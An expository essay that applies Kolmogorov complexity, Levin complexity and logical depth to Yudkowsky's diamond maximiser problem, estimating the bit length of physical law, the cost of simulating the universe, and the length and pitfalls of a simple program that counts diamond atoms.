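# The length of a goal's description and the cost of simulating the world it refers to

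## How program length and running time are measured, and why diamond is the test case

Algorithmic information theory is a branch of computer science that measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently between 1964 and 1966. Solomonoff was working on prediction, Kolmogorov on information and Chaitin on randomness (Bédard, 2025, *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*). Their measure applies to goals as well as to numbers and pictures. For a machine to pursue a goal, the goal has to be written in a form the machine can evaluate. That text has a length in bits, and running it takes some number of steps. A rule only a few bits long can take impractically many steps to run, and a goal's length in English is a poor guide to either number.

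"Make as much diamond as possible" is a well-known example from AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. The sentence has only six words, but to check it against the world, a machine seems to need to know where the carbon atoms are and what each is bonded to, which suggests simulating the world atom by atom. *Diamond maximizer*, by the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), turned the sentence into a formal problem. Explaining why that problem is hard requires a way to count bits and a way to count steps.

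### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer, called the reference machine, print x and halt. A universal computer is one that can run any program, given the program's text. Anything that can be encoded in bits has a Kolmogorov complexity, including numbers, photographs, genomes and other programs. Bédard distinguishes a plain version of the measure from a "prefix" version, in which every program must mark its own end so that programs can follow one another without separators. For a string of n bits, the two versions differ by at most a small multiple of log n.

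A string of a million 1s has a very low K. Its program is a loop that prints "1", together with the number 1,000,000, which can itself be shortened to 10^6. A string that records a million coin tosses almost always has a K close to its own length. K is never much more than that, because a program can always contain the string and print it, and a counting argument shows that K is rarely much less. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n − 10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, and each program prints at most one string. Fewer than one string in a thousand can therefore be shortened by more than ten bits.

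These cases are hard to tell apart by eye. The border of the Mandelbrot set shows new spirals and filaments at every magnification, yet the whole figure comes from one rule: for each point c of the plane, start with z = 0, repeatedly replace z by z^2 + c, and colour the point black if z stays bounded. A program of a few lines can draw the figure at a stated size, with a stated limit on the repetitions. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of mathematics and alignment, uses the figure to distinguish visible detail from complexity. It adds that a small piece cut from deep inside the set can have a higher K than the whole, because the program for the piece must also contain its coordinates.

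Such coordinates are an address, and an address can be as long as the thing it points to. Scientific American's *The Strange Story of the Algorithm Meant to Solve Life, the Universe* inadvertently gives an example. The digits 25041903 occur in the decimal expansion of π, starting at place 40,122,575. Describing the number by its place in π replaces eight digits with eight other digits and also requires a program for π.

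The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the machine is given y. If the second printing of a novel corrects one word, its conditional complexity given the first printing is tiny, because the program only has to specify the word's position and its replacement. Supplying y never raises the complexity by more than a constant, since a program can ignore y. Human language also relies on what the listener already has. The word "diamond" can be seven letters long because the listener knows the concept. Likewise, the six words of the goal are an upper bound on its complexity given an English speaker's knowledge of the world, but not for a machine that starts with nothing.

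### What changes with the machine

K depends on the reference machine, and the result that makes it usable anyway is the invariance theorem. For two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The theorem excludes a few contrived universal machines, such as one that accepts programs only in a padded form. To prove it, we put an interpreter for V, written in the language of U, in front of the shortest program for x on V. The combination runs on U and prints x, and the interpreter has the same length whatever x is. The same argument works with U and V swapped, so c is the length of the longer interpreter. For a string of a billion bits, an interpreter of a few thousand bits makes a negligible difference.

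The theorem does not determine which of two particular finite objects is more complex. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, point out that if one string has a lower K than another, a different universal machine can reverse the order. Such a machine can be built by adding a rule to the old one, so that a very short program runs the long program for the string that had the higher K. The long program is then part of the machine, and K does not count the length of the machine's own description.

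Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, met the same objection after a talk printed as *Complexity in the Universe*. An audience member imagined an operating system that prints the human genome whenever somebody presses "H". Bennett answered that a computer with the genome built in could not fairly be called simple, and that even on this machine, complexities would differ from their usual values by at most a rather large constant, the information content of the genome. Similarly, on a machine with a built-in one-bit instruction for "return the amount of diamond", the test for diamond is one bit long, and the invariance theorem still holds.

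The constants are probably modest unless the machines have been rigged. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reproduces a 1965 remark in which Kolmogorov supposed that reasonable choices would agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Bennett estimated that one simple universal computer typically needs a few thousand bits of overhead to simulate another. Attempts to eliminate the dependence on the choice of machine have not succeeded. Markus Müller tried to weight computers by how hard it is for other computers to emulate them. In a 2010 abstract that Bédard reprints, he reported proving that no stable weighting of all computers exists and gave a physical reason to expect every similar attempt to fail.

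The claim that a goal "takes 800 bits" means little unless it specifies the machine. Switching machines might change whether an 800-bit goal ranks below a 1,200-bit one, but a thousand-bit goal will still rank below a billion-bit one unless someone has built the billion bits into the new machine's hardware.

### Why only upper bounds are on offer

No program computes K. Suppose a program M did. A second program could then go through all strings in order, use M to find the complexity of each, and print the first string whose K exceeds one million. If M and the extra instructions take 10,000 bits, specifying the number one million adds about 40, so the second program is roughly 10,040 bits long. But no program of a million bits or fewer can print a string whose K exceeds one million, so M cannot exist. If M were longer, a larger threshold would produce the same contradiction. Bédard presents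 the argument as a tamed version of Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that nobody can describe in fewer than some fixed number of syllables", a phrase that itself describes the number in fewer.

Trying programs one at a time, shortest first, is not a reliable way to find K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x, because some programs run forever and no general method can identify them all in advance. A search can instead run all programs in parallel, a few steps of each in turn, and record the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. That record eventually equals K(x), but there is no general way to tell when it does, because a shorter, slower program that is still running might also print x.

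Lower bounds on complexity are harder to establish. Chaitin proved that every fixed system of axioms has a threshold, and that the system cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it. Bédard illustrates this with ZFC, the usual axioms of mathematics, assuming those axioms have a complexity of 5,000 bits. Almost all 6,000-bit strings would then have a complexity above 5,000 bits, but ZFC could not prove this for any particular one.

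The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in *Scientific American*, suggests using a program such as gzip as a crude approximation to K, whereas Shalizi (2015), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, holds that no algorithm approximates K and mentions gzip by name. Both are partly right. A compressed file together with its decompressor is a program, so their combined size is an upper bound on K. But the bound can be arbitrarily far above K, and the gap is large for the digits of π, which gzip can barely compress.

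In practice, people therefore exhibit a program, count its bits and claim that K is *at most* that number. Writing a short description of a goal proves that one exists, but Chaitin's theorem mostly rules out proving that a goal has no short description, as many people believe is true of human values. Failed attempts to write one and arguments about where the information came from can make that claim plausible but usually can't prove it.

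### Counting the steps as well

Running time does not enter into K at all. How much this leaves out is easiest to see in an example of Bédard's, a message consisting of the first ten billion decimal digits of π. By its digit frequencies the message looks random, and a code based on those frequencies needs at least 3.3 bits per digit, or 33 billion bits. A sender whose receiver owns a computer can instead send the formula

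π = 4 (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …)

and ask for ten billion digits. As a program this might take 1,000 bits. Then the receiver has to run it. After N terms the sum is still off by about 1/N, so ten billion correct digits require a number of terms that is itself a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. A computer adding a trillion terms a second since the Big Bang would by now have about 29 digits right.

A slightly longer formula avoids this problem. In 1706 John Machin found that π = 16 arctan(1/5) − 4 arctan(1/239), and each term in the series for these arctangents adds more than one digit of accuracy. Computing ten billion digits this way takes roughly 10^20 single-digit operations, a large but feasible computation. The program lengths below are rough guesses, and the comparison does not depend on them.

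| Program for ten billion digits of π | Length in bits | Steps | Length + log₂ of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store the digits and print them | 33 billion | about 10^10 | 33 billion |
| 4 (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …) | 1,000 | more than 10^(10^10) | 33 billion |
| Machin's formula | 1,500 | about 10^20 | under 1,600 |

Measured by length alone, the slow series wins. The last column is the sum that Leonid Levin proposed, and by that measure the series is no better than storing the digits. The Levin complexity Kt(x) is the least value, over all programs p that print x, of

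length of p + log₂ (number of steps p takes).

An extra bit of program is worth adding if it at least halves the running time. Baez and Stay (2010), in *Algorithmic Thermodynamics*, motivate the measure with a very short program that runs for a million years before it answers, and note that Kt, unlike K, is computable. This is because a program that simply stores x and prints it puts an upper bound, B, on Kt(x). According to *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021), this bound is the length of x plus the logarithm of that length plus a constant. A program of length l that runs for more than 2^(B − l) steps cannot give a value below B, so a search can stop each program after a known number of steps and is sure to finish, though it takes exponentially long for long strings.

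Kt still adds very little for long running times. A computation of 10^100 steps, far more than any physical computer will ever perform, adds only 332 bits to the total. Determining whether a real machine could finish the job requires a hard time limit. The time-bounded complexity K^t(x), defined for instance in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, with t chosen in advance. It is a different measure from Levin's Kt, despite the similar notation. As t grows, K^t(x) falls to K(x). The difference, K^t(x) − K(x), is the number of extra bits of program length that the time limit requires. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) calls it basic computational depth.

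Bennett's logical depth measures how long the short programs for a string take to run. In the simplest version, the depth of x at significance b is the least running time among programs that print x and are at most b bits longer than the shortest one. Bennett prefers a version that weights all the programs for x by their length, and counts x as deeper than t if those that finish within t steps carry less than a fraction 2^(−b) of the total weight. A coin-toss string is shallow because printing it verbatim is fast and no shorter program exists. A string of a million 1s is also shallow, because the short loop that prints it is fast. An object is deep if it has a short program and every program of about that length is slow.

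Without the allowance of b bits, the definition of depth is fragile. In the π example, the slow series may well be shorter than Machin's formula, but a difference of 500 bits shouldn't make the digits count as extremely deep. *On the logical depth function* (2013) shows more generally that changing b by a single bit can change the depth enormously, so any figure for depth has to come with its b. Depth also varies more from machine to machine than K does, since one universal computer may need, say, the square of another's running time.

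No formula turns the length of a program into a limit on its running time. The clearest evidence comes from the Busy Beaver problem, which asks for the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n internal states can take on an initially blank tape before it halts. With five states and two symbols, the table of rules has ten entries. Each entry gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and a next state or a halt, which makes at most 24 options, so 46 bits are enough to describe the entire machine. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, proved that the longest-running of these machines that eventually halts takes 47,176,870 steps. They had to decide whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, and they checked the proof by computer. As n increases, the maximum eventually outgrows every function that a computer can calculate.

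A slow program doesn't show that its output is deep, because a faster program for the same output may exist. Bennett's example is an old rock, which is shallow despite its long history because a computer could reproduce its ageing quickly. He also constructs strings that are provably deep, by having a short program search through all fast computations and print the first string of a given length that they are unlikely to produce. Whether physical systems in general have shortcuts like the rock's is unknown. A clever algorithm might predict the result of every exponentially long process in a system of limited size in a reasonable time. Most complexity theorists doubt it, but their doubt depends on the unproved conjecture that the complexity classes P and PSPACE differ. The claim that checking a goal means simulating every atom in the world is therefore a claim about the methods people know.

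### The diamond maximiser

Yudkowsky's problem is to write a program for an agent that, if run on a finite but unphysically large computer, would create about as much diamond as any agent physically could. He chose diamond because it has a crisp chemical definition, roughly carbon atoms that each share bonds with exactly four other carbon atoms. People dispute what happiness and justice mean, and an agent could satisfy a careless definition of either in a way its author never foresaw. He argues that a sufficiently exact definition of diamond should in theory avoid these difficulties. If the problem is still hard, then the complexity of human values is not the only source of difficulty in giving goals to machines.

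The unlimited computer serves a similar purpose. It removes the computational limits on search, prediction and planning, so nobody can blame a failure on slow hardware. In the terms used above, the problem is posed under K, which does not count steps, and a solution would be an existence proof rather than a design. Yudkowsky argues that people cannot even describe how to make lots of diamond with unlimited computing power, let alone how to achieve something valuable with limited computing power.

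Much remains unsolved even so. Since the imagined computer is a physical object inside the world, the agent has to reason about itself. It must keep its goal when it modifies itself or builds helpers, and it must understand that an anvil dropped on its hardware would stop it from carrying out its plans. Other agents may be able to predict what it will do, which raises problems in decision theory. And if the laws of physics are unknown at the start, the agent must find carbon in whatever model of the world it ends up with, which may not contain atoms in any recognisable form. Yudkowsky calls this last problem ontology identification. He also describes a reduced version, the unreflective diamond maximiser, whose computer is outside the world it acts on and in which no other agents predict its actions. He thinks it plausible that ontology identification is the main difficulty remaining in that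 version.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented on the page that diamond was a good example to have at hand, but he doubted it was much easier than the problem people really care about. He may be right about the agent as a whole, but the objection is weaker against using diamond as a yardstick for description length. That use relies only on the easier part of the problem, since a person can try to write a test for diamond and then count its length.

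The length that matters for a goal is that of a program that takes *any* state of the world and returns the right amount of diamond. This differs from the K of a single answer. The amount of diamond on Earth at noon tomorrow is a number, and every number has a program that prints it, so the K of the answer is small whatever the laws of physics are. Bennett mentions that one can start a single particle in a suitably complicated box so that it enters a marked region if and only if White has a winning strategy in chess. The answer is one bit long, and either "print yes" or "print no" is a correct program for it, but knowing this doesn't help anyone find out which one is correct.

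We can call this program the diamond test, and the program that computes the history of the world from its laws and initial state the world program. The goal is then measured by the length of the diamond test, the length of the world program, and the number of steps it takes to run them. The combined length can be less than the sum of the two lengths. Bédard proves, for the prefix version of K, that the complexity of a pair is that of one member plus that of the other *given* the shortest program for the first, up to a constant. So if the world program already contains protons and electrons, the diamond test can refer to them and only has to add what is new. There is no obvious way to make a similar saving in steps, because the world program has to produce a state before the diamond test can read it, and a state that lists every atom is a far longer string than either program.

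## Writing the laws of physics as a program

Nobody has written the world program in full, but several people have estimated its length. One well-known estimate comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 blog post *Complexity and Intelligence*, in which he imagined a computer with unlimited memory running our laws of physics from the Big Bang onwards, through all of space and every quantum branch. He wrote that everything this produced, including every planet, species and civilisation, would have a Kolmogorov complexity of 500 bits, "or whatever the size of the true laws of physics" when written as equations on paper.

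That qualification matters more than the number. Later in the same post he treats a 400-bit program as about as compact as our own laws. When a reader asked online where the 500 came from, another answered that it was a guess and that a definite number reads better. The guess doesn't weaken the post's argument, which holds as long as the laws are short compared with the universe they produce. It is less useful for working out how much of a goal's length comes from describing physics.

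### Counting the constants

The laws of physics contain numbers that no accepted theory predicts, such as the masses of particles and the strengths of forces. *Numerical search for a fundamental theory* cites a list of 26 and estimates that new data will require about six more. The speed of light does not add to the total, because a suitable choice of units makes it equal to 1. A constant with six to nine correct decimal digits takes 20 to 30 bits, so 26 of them take 520 to 780 bits, which exceeds the budget of 500 even without counting the equations.

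Nielsen, Surlykke and Rugh made a more careful count in *Seeking inspiration from the Standard Model in order to go beyond it*. The Standard Model is the theory of all known particles and forces except gravity. For a constant k with measurement uncertainty Δk, they counted log₂(k/Δk) bits, so a constant known to one part in a thousand carries about ten. In the early 1990s the model's 19 or so measured constants came to 116 bits, or about 150 after an allowance for values that are surprisingly large or small. The masses of the electron and its two heavier relatives accounted for 46 of the 116 bits, and the six quark masses, which are hard to measure, for only 11. The discrete choices in the model, such as which symmetries it has, brought the total to around 200 bits.

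This total depends on how precisely physicists had measured the constants, and each further decimal digit of a constant adds 3.3 bits. The number of digits the world program needs depends on how closely its output has to match the world. *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter, 2009), which compares theories of the whole universe by program length, gives a rule for smooth models. With n observations, each constant has to be accurate to about 1/√n, which takes ½ log₂ n bits. Even for 10^90 observations, that is only 150 bits per constant, or 3,900 bits for all 26.

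Physicists hope that a deeper theory will derive some constants from others. That would shorten the program only if the derivation took fewer bits than the digits it replaced. A theory removes constants by adding relations among those that remain, as *A Bayesian Foundation for Physical Theories* (2010) points out, and these relations lengthen its equations. Nielsen and colleagues examined a scheme that produced 13 measured quantities from 7 inputs, an apparent saving of 30 bits. By their crude estimate, choosing the scheme's details to make it fit had used about 26 of those bits, leaving a saving of about 4.

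### From the equation to a program

The equations look short. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, Carroll (2021) writes the physics behind daily life as one formula, known as the Core Theory. It combines the Standard Model with a version of Einstein's theory of gravity that holds where gravity is weak. In a quantum field theory, fields fill all of space, and particles are the discrete steps in which a field can gain or lose energy. For any two arrangements of the fields, the formula gives a number that can be used to calculate the probability of going from the first to the second. It has one term each for gravity, the other forces and the motion of matter particles, and a few terms for the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass.

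The formula applies to particles with energies below a cutoff, which Carroll sets at 10^11 electronvolts because accelerators have thoroughly explored energies up to that point. Chemistry happens at a few electronvolts. Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes 3.6, and even the nuclear reactions in the Sun involve no more than about 10^8. The formula ends with an infinite series of correction terms, but a program can leave them out at chemical energies. The terms have rising powers of the cutoff in their denominators, so even the first of them should be more than ten billion times smaller than the main terms.

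Carroll offers good reasons to think that the formula is missing nothing important to ordinary matter, though he does not claim a proof. He argues that an unknown particle that affected electrons strongly enough to matter in daily life would also appear in collisions between electrons and their antiparticles. Physicists have used such collisions to count the kinds of light, weakly interacting particle. They found 2.9840, with an uncertainty of 0.0082, and the three known neutrinos account for all of it. Carroll's claim does not cover dark matter, black holes or the very early universe.

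A one-line formula is short for a reader who knows field theory, but a machine also needs definitions of the symbols, of complex numbers and of integration, and a method for turning the formula into a calculation. Nielsen and colleagues left all of this out of their 200 bits because they wanted to measure how much physicists still had to explain. They compared spelling out the concepts to rewriting an elegant Pascal program in machine language, which makes it look horribly complicated.

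Hutter allows three pages of logic for the laws of physics, with one page for the equations and constants, one for the meaning of the symbols and one for the underlying mathematics. He estimates that writing this as a program in C would take about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, which is 160,000 bits. He conjectures that the shortest program on a universal Turing machine might be only a tenth as long, about 16,000 bits, and calls all of this a "quick rule-of-thumb guess". He thinks string theory would not shorten the program. Its equations are more elegant, but the program would have to specify which of the theory's many solutions describes our universe, and that takes about as much space as the simpler equations save.

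Practical experience gives a similar figure. In an online discussion of the 500 bits, one participant reported writing a simulation of the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together, in a few hundred lines of code. At 40 characters a line, 300 lines come to 12,000 bytes, or roughly 100,000 bits before compression. The programmer thought the rest of the Standard Model would add only a few more lines. This is probably optimistic, because the simulation replaces continuous space with a lattice of points, and physicists have no agreed way to do the same for the weak force, which acts differently on left-handed and right-handed particles. Lattice programs also usually calculate averages, such as the mass of the proton, and do not simulate events forward in time.

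| Estimate | What it includes | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and colleagues | Measured constants and discrete choices of the Standard Model | about 200 |
| *Complexity and Intelligence* | The true laws, as a guess | 500 |
| 26 constants at 20 to 30 bits | Constants only | 520–780 |
| Hutter, shortest program | Standard Model and gravity, with all the mathematics | about 16,000 |
| Lattice program, uncompressed | Strong force only | about 100,000 |
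| Hutter, ordinary C program | Standard Model and gravity, with all the mathematics | about 160,000 |

Most of the disagreement is about what is built into the machine. A few hundred bits is a reasonable guess for the conditional complexity of the laws, given a library of mathematics and field theory. For a machine that starts with nothing, 16,000 bits is more realistic, since the overhead between simple universal computers, which Bennett puts at a few thousand bits, is already several times 500. Nobody has produced the program, so even the largest number in the table is an estimate and not yet an upper bound. The calculations below use 16,000 bits, which is about a page of text.

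### The initial state and the clock

Laws only say how one state leads to the next, so the program also needs a state to start from. If each state has exactly one successor, the rest is simple. A program that contains the laws, the initial state and a number t can apply the laws t times and print the result, so

K(state at time t) ≤ K(laws) + K(initial state) + about log₂ t.

The word "about" covers a constant and, for the prefix version of K, a few extra bits. Even when t is the age of the universe, it takes few bits to write. The Planck time, about 5 × 10^−44 seconds, is the scale at which gravity and quantum effects become comparable, and many physicists suspect that shorter intervals have no meaning. *The Observer World* (2026) gives the time since the Big Bang as 8 × 10^60 Planck times, which takes 203 bits to write. In a deterministic world, a complete record of what every particle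 is doing now would therefore have a description only about 220 bits longer than that of the laws and the initial state.

In *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, Aaronson uses this bound to show why K is a poor measure of disorder. As milk mixes into coffee, the cup looks more disordered, but if the mixing is deterministic, K can grow no faster than log t. One remedy he considers is to limit the program's running time. The short program replays the whole history, so a strict time limit rules it out, and the length of the shortest program that meets the limit can grow much faster than log t.

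The bound also refines a claim in *Complexity and Intelligence*, that a closed system without true randomness can never increase in Kolmogorov complexity. This is right for the history as a whole, since the program that prints it never changes. But a program that prints the state at a single moment must also specify the time t. If the world never repeats a state, t is unavoidable, because anyone with the laws, the initial state and the state at time t could recover t by rerunning the history and counting the steps until that state appears. So given the laws and the initial state, the complexity of a later state equals the complexity of t, up to a constant.

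Whether the total is small depends on the initial state. Cosmologists describe the early universe as hot, dense and almost perfectly uniform, and a uniform state has a short description. But the Core Theory does not cover the earliest and simplest stage. A program restricted to known physics has to start later, when the universe already contained the slight irregularities that grew into galaxies, and it must either list them or generate them. In the leading account, called inflation, these irregularities began as quantum fluctuations, so a program that generates them must specify random outcomes instead of a detailed initial state.

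### Random outcomes, all branches and all universes

Quantum mechanics, in its usual presentation, gives only the probabilities of measurement results, so a program for the actual history of the world must also contain the results. Results with a joint probability P take log₂(1/P) bits, and Hutter notes that if they really are random, almost certainly no code is much shorter. In a speck of material with 10^18 radioactive atoms, each atom has an even chance of decaying within one half-life, so a record of which ones did takes 10^18 bits, about sixty trillion times the length of the laws.

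The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suspects that the randomness is only apparent. His *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes a universe whose noise comes from a short pseudo-random generator, a program whose output looks like coin tosses, and predicts that radioactive decays in our own universe follow a similar pattern that nobody has found yet. If so, a short program could again generate the universe's whole history. Measurements cannot refute the idea, because a string that passes every known test of randomness may still have a short description, but no experiment so far supports it.

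Another way to avoid listing the outcomes is to compute all of them. Between measurements, a quantum system evolves by the Schrödinger equation, which is deterministic. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, it always evolves that way, and every possible result occurs in some branch of the world. Yudkowsky's 500 bits are for a program that runs every branch. Such a program contains no record of outcomes, although picking out one branch afterwards would take as many bits as the record. An agent may not need to pick out a branch to evaluate a goal. When it chooses between two actions, it cannot know how the quantum events will turn out, so it needs the average amount of diamond over the branches, weighted by their probabilities, and it can calculate this from the output of a program that computes every branch.

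Schmidhuber's *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997) proposes a program that runs every computable universe. It lists all possible programs in order of length and runs the first on every second step, the second on every second remaining step, and so on, so that each step of each universe is eventually computed. One of the paper's headings is "All Universes are Cheaper Than Just One", because the program doesn't need to include any physics and is therefore shorter than the laws of our universe.

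This saving in length disappears when someone wants to use the output, because finding our universe in it requires specifying which of the programs is ours, and that takes the 16,000 bits again. Hutter shows that the all-universes program together with this specification is slightly longer than the laws alone. He takes the idea to an absurd extreme with an even shorter program, which writes the whole numbers in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). Every finite string occurs somewhere in the result, including a complete record of our universe, but specifying where that record is takes as many bits as the record itself contains.

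A second objection is running time. In the 1997 schedule, the program at place k in the list gets one step in every 2^k. A program of 16,000 bits is at roughly place 2^16,000, so it gets one step in about every 2^(2^16,000). Schmidhuber later adapted a search method of Levin's, which runs each universe as quickly as its fastest program would run alone, apart from a constant factor. Under Levin's method, a program of l bits gets about 2^−l of the steps, so the factor for our universe is around 2^16,000. This factor counts as 16,000 bits in Kt, so running all universes saves the 16,000 bits that describe our laws but adds about the same number for running time.

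### If physics is not computable

The argument so far assumes that a program can compute the world. Schmidhuber makes this explicit by assuming that time advances in discrete steps and that a finite number of bits describes each state. In known physics, however, space, time and fields are continuous, and a constant of nature might be a real number whose digits no program can generate. No finite program could then express the exact laws. Hutter replies that observations have finite accuracy, so a finite number of digits is enough to account for them.

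The equations could also have solutions that no computer can calculate. Mathematicians have constructed initial conditions for the ordinary wave equation that a computer can calculate to any accuracy, but that lead to a solution no computer can calculate. The known examples depend on waves far rougher than any that seem to occur in nature. Schmidhuber gives a more direct example, a universe in which the nth random event depends on whether the nth computer program ever halts. One sentence specifies that universe, but no ordinary program can print its history, because such a program would solve the halting problem. Chaos is a less serious problem. The motion of three bodies under gravity can magnify tiny errors enormously, but a program can always predict further ahead by carrying more digits.

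Hutter also tries to remove the continuum. In a universe of tiny balls moving through continuous space, one can go through all the points of space and time with rational coordinates and write 1 where there is a ball and 0 where there is none. This string describes the universe exactly. But it only partly solves the problem, because a string of 0s and 1s can be uncomputable, as the halting example shows.

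The best evidence that the laws of physics are computable comes from quantum computing. Lloyd writes in *Computational capacity of the universe* that a quantum computer can simulate any quantum system whose parts interact locally, to any desired accuracy, and that an ordinary computer can imitate a quantum computer if it has enough time. The main open case is gravity at very high energies, because physicists have no complete quantum theory of it. Diamonds do not depend on that theory, so even if no program could capture the exact laws, one that got the atoms approximately right would be enough to count diamond.

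### Counting the steps

Seth Lloyd, who works on quantum computing at MIT, calculated how much computation the universe could have performed so far. He started from Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin's theorem that a quantum system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy takes at least πħ/(2E) to change into a state completely distinguishable from its current one, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. If each such change counts as one operation, the system's energy limits how many operations it can perform per second. Lloyd applied this limit to all the matter within the distance light could have travelled since the Big Bang and got about 10^120 operations. *The Observer World* gets 10^121 from the same theorem.

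Entropy limits memory in a similar way. If every degree of freedom of every particle stored information, the observable universe could hold about 10^90 bits, or about 10^120 if gravity can store information too. Lloyd qualifies the second figure, again because no full quantum theory of gravity exists.

Lloyd interprets the numbers in two ways that he thinks should be uncontroversial. They are an upper limit on the computing that all the matter in the universe could have done, and a lower limit on the computing a quantum computer would have to do to simulate the universe directly. Together, these limits imply that such a computer would have to be at least as capable as the universe itself, so nobody could build one inside it. For comparison, his deliberately generous estimate for all the computers in existence around 2001 was 10^31 operations in two years.

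These numbers are for a quantum computer. A direct simulation on an ordinary computer needs far more memory and steps, because the general state of n quantum bits is a list of 2^n numbers, one for each combination of 0s and 1s, and the simulation has to update the whole list. For 300 quantum bits, the list has about 2 × 10^90 entries, more than Lloyd's limit on the memory of the observable universe. For 10^90 quantum bits, it has 2^(10^90) entries, and the simulation takes at least that many steps.

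### Converting steps into bits

In Kt, the 10^120 operations of the quantum simulation count as log₂(10^120), or about 399 bits. This is a fortieth of the length of the laws, so simulating the entire universe adds little to the total. The classical simulation takes something like 10^120 × 2^(10^90) steps, which count as 10^90 + 399 bits, nearly 10^86 times the length of the program.

Writing down the present state of the observable universe, in a single branch, would take at most about 10^90 bits. By Kt on a classical machine, a program that runs the laws of physics by brute force therefore has no advantage over a verbatim record. The same was true of the slow series for π. Levin defined Kt for programs that print one fixed string, but a quantum computer returns a random sample, so the 399 bits are only the contribution from the number of steps and not strictly a value of Kt.

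The invariance theorem implies that K is almost the same on both machines, because an interpreter for quantum programs is short. The theorem does not cover running time, and the choice between these two reasonable machines changes the total from about 16,000 bits to about 10^90 bits.

| Rule for counting time | Universe on a quantum machine | Universe on a classical machine, by brute force |
|---|---|---|
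| Ignore it, as K does | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| One bit per doubling, as in Kt | about 400 bits | about 10^90 bits |
| One bit per step | 10^120 bits | 2^(10^90) bits |
| Hard limit of 10^31 steps | over the limit | over the limit |

The mathematics alone doesn't determine which of these rules to use. Schmidhuber proposes a version of the second as a law about which universes exist. Under his "speed prior", if all universes are computed in the fastest way, the total probability of everything that takes longer than t steps to compute is inversely proportional to t. The probability that our universe will last 2^n times as long as it has so far is therefore at most 2^−n. He offers the rule as a natural postulate, and a person who rejects it keeps everything K provides. Someone who has to run the program on real hardware is bound by the last row.

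The figure of 10^90 bits is for one method, and could be far more than is needed. Nobody has proved that a classical computer needs exponentially many steps to simulate a quantum one, though most specialists believe it. More importantly, much of the world does not require such detail. An astronomer can predict a planet's orbit without listing its possible quantum states.

Simulating a smaller part of the world also reduces the number of steps. The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10^24 kilograms, and by Lloyd's formula a quantum simulation of it would take up to 10^83 operations for one year. This is 10^37 times fewer than for the universe, but the logarithm falls only from 399 bits to 276. However, the smaller simulation cannot start from the Big Bang, so it needs the present state of the Earth. The Earth has around 10^50 atoms, and describing them at ten bits per atom takes 10^51 bits. On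 a quantum machine in a deterministic world, simulating only the Earth therefore adds 10^51 bits of description to save about 120 bits of running time.

Starting a simulation from the Earth's atoms instead of the Big Bang lengthens the program less if the world has real randomness. A run from the Big Bang then has to include the random outcomes that led to this particular Earth, which Yudkowsky estimates take about as many bits as listing its atoms. On a classical machine, simulating only the Earth is far better with or without real randomness. If ten quantum bits per atom are enough, brute force takes about 2^(10^51) steps, so the initial state and the running time each contribute around 10^51 bits, compared with 10^90 for the universe.

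## Writing a test for diamond when the physics is known

Suppose the world program is finished and conveniently prints, for any moment, a list of atoms with each atom's element and the atoms it is bonded to. The diamond test then has to count the carbon atoms that are covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a toy data format that makes this easy to code. Each carbon atom is an object of type 6, followed by a list of its bonded neighbours, so a carbon atom inside a diamond is a 6 followed by exactly four other 6s.

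Let Z(a) be the atomic number of atom a, which is 6 for carbon, and let N(a) be the set of atoms it has bonds to. The amount of diamond in a state s is then

D(s) = the number of atoms a in s with Z(a) = 6, |N(a)| = 4, and Z(b) = 6 for every b in N(a).

In the programming language Python, this takes four lines:

```
count = 0
for a in atoms:
    if a.Z == 6 and [b.Z for b in a.bonds] == [6,6,6,6]:
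        count += 1
```

The code has 101 characters, including spaces and line breaks, which is 808 bits at eight bits per character. Shorter variable names would save over a hundred bits. A machine without Python would also need an interpreter, but the test only uses a loop, a comparison and a counter, so a few thousand bits should be plenty. By this count the test is about a twentieth of the length of the laws of physics. The format of the list matters much more than the choice of language, because the world program already determines what an atom is, which atoms are carbon, and which pairs are bonded.

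### Substances that break the definition

Every carbon atom deep inside a perfect diamond passes the test. Atoms on the surface fail because they have fewer than four carbon neighbours and are usually bonded to hydrogen or oxygen instead. This hardly matters for a gemstone, since a one-carat diamond contains about 10^22 atoms and fewer than one in a million of them are on the surface. But a cube of diamond two nanometres across has only around 1,400 atoms, and over a quarter of them are on the surface. Impurities also lower the count. When a nitrogen atom replaces a carbon atom, the count falls by five, because one carbon is missing and its four neighbours now fail the test.

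Neopentane is a worse false positive, because it is a gas at room temperature. Its molecule has a central carbon atom bonded to four others, each of which holds three hydrogen atoms. The central atom passes the test, so each molecule scores 1, and a large enough tank of neopentane scores higher than any diamond jewel.

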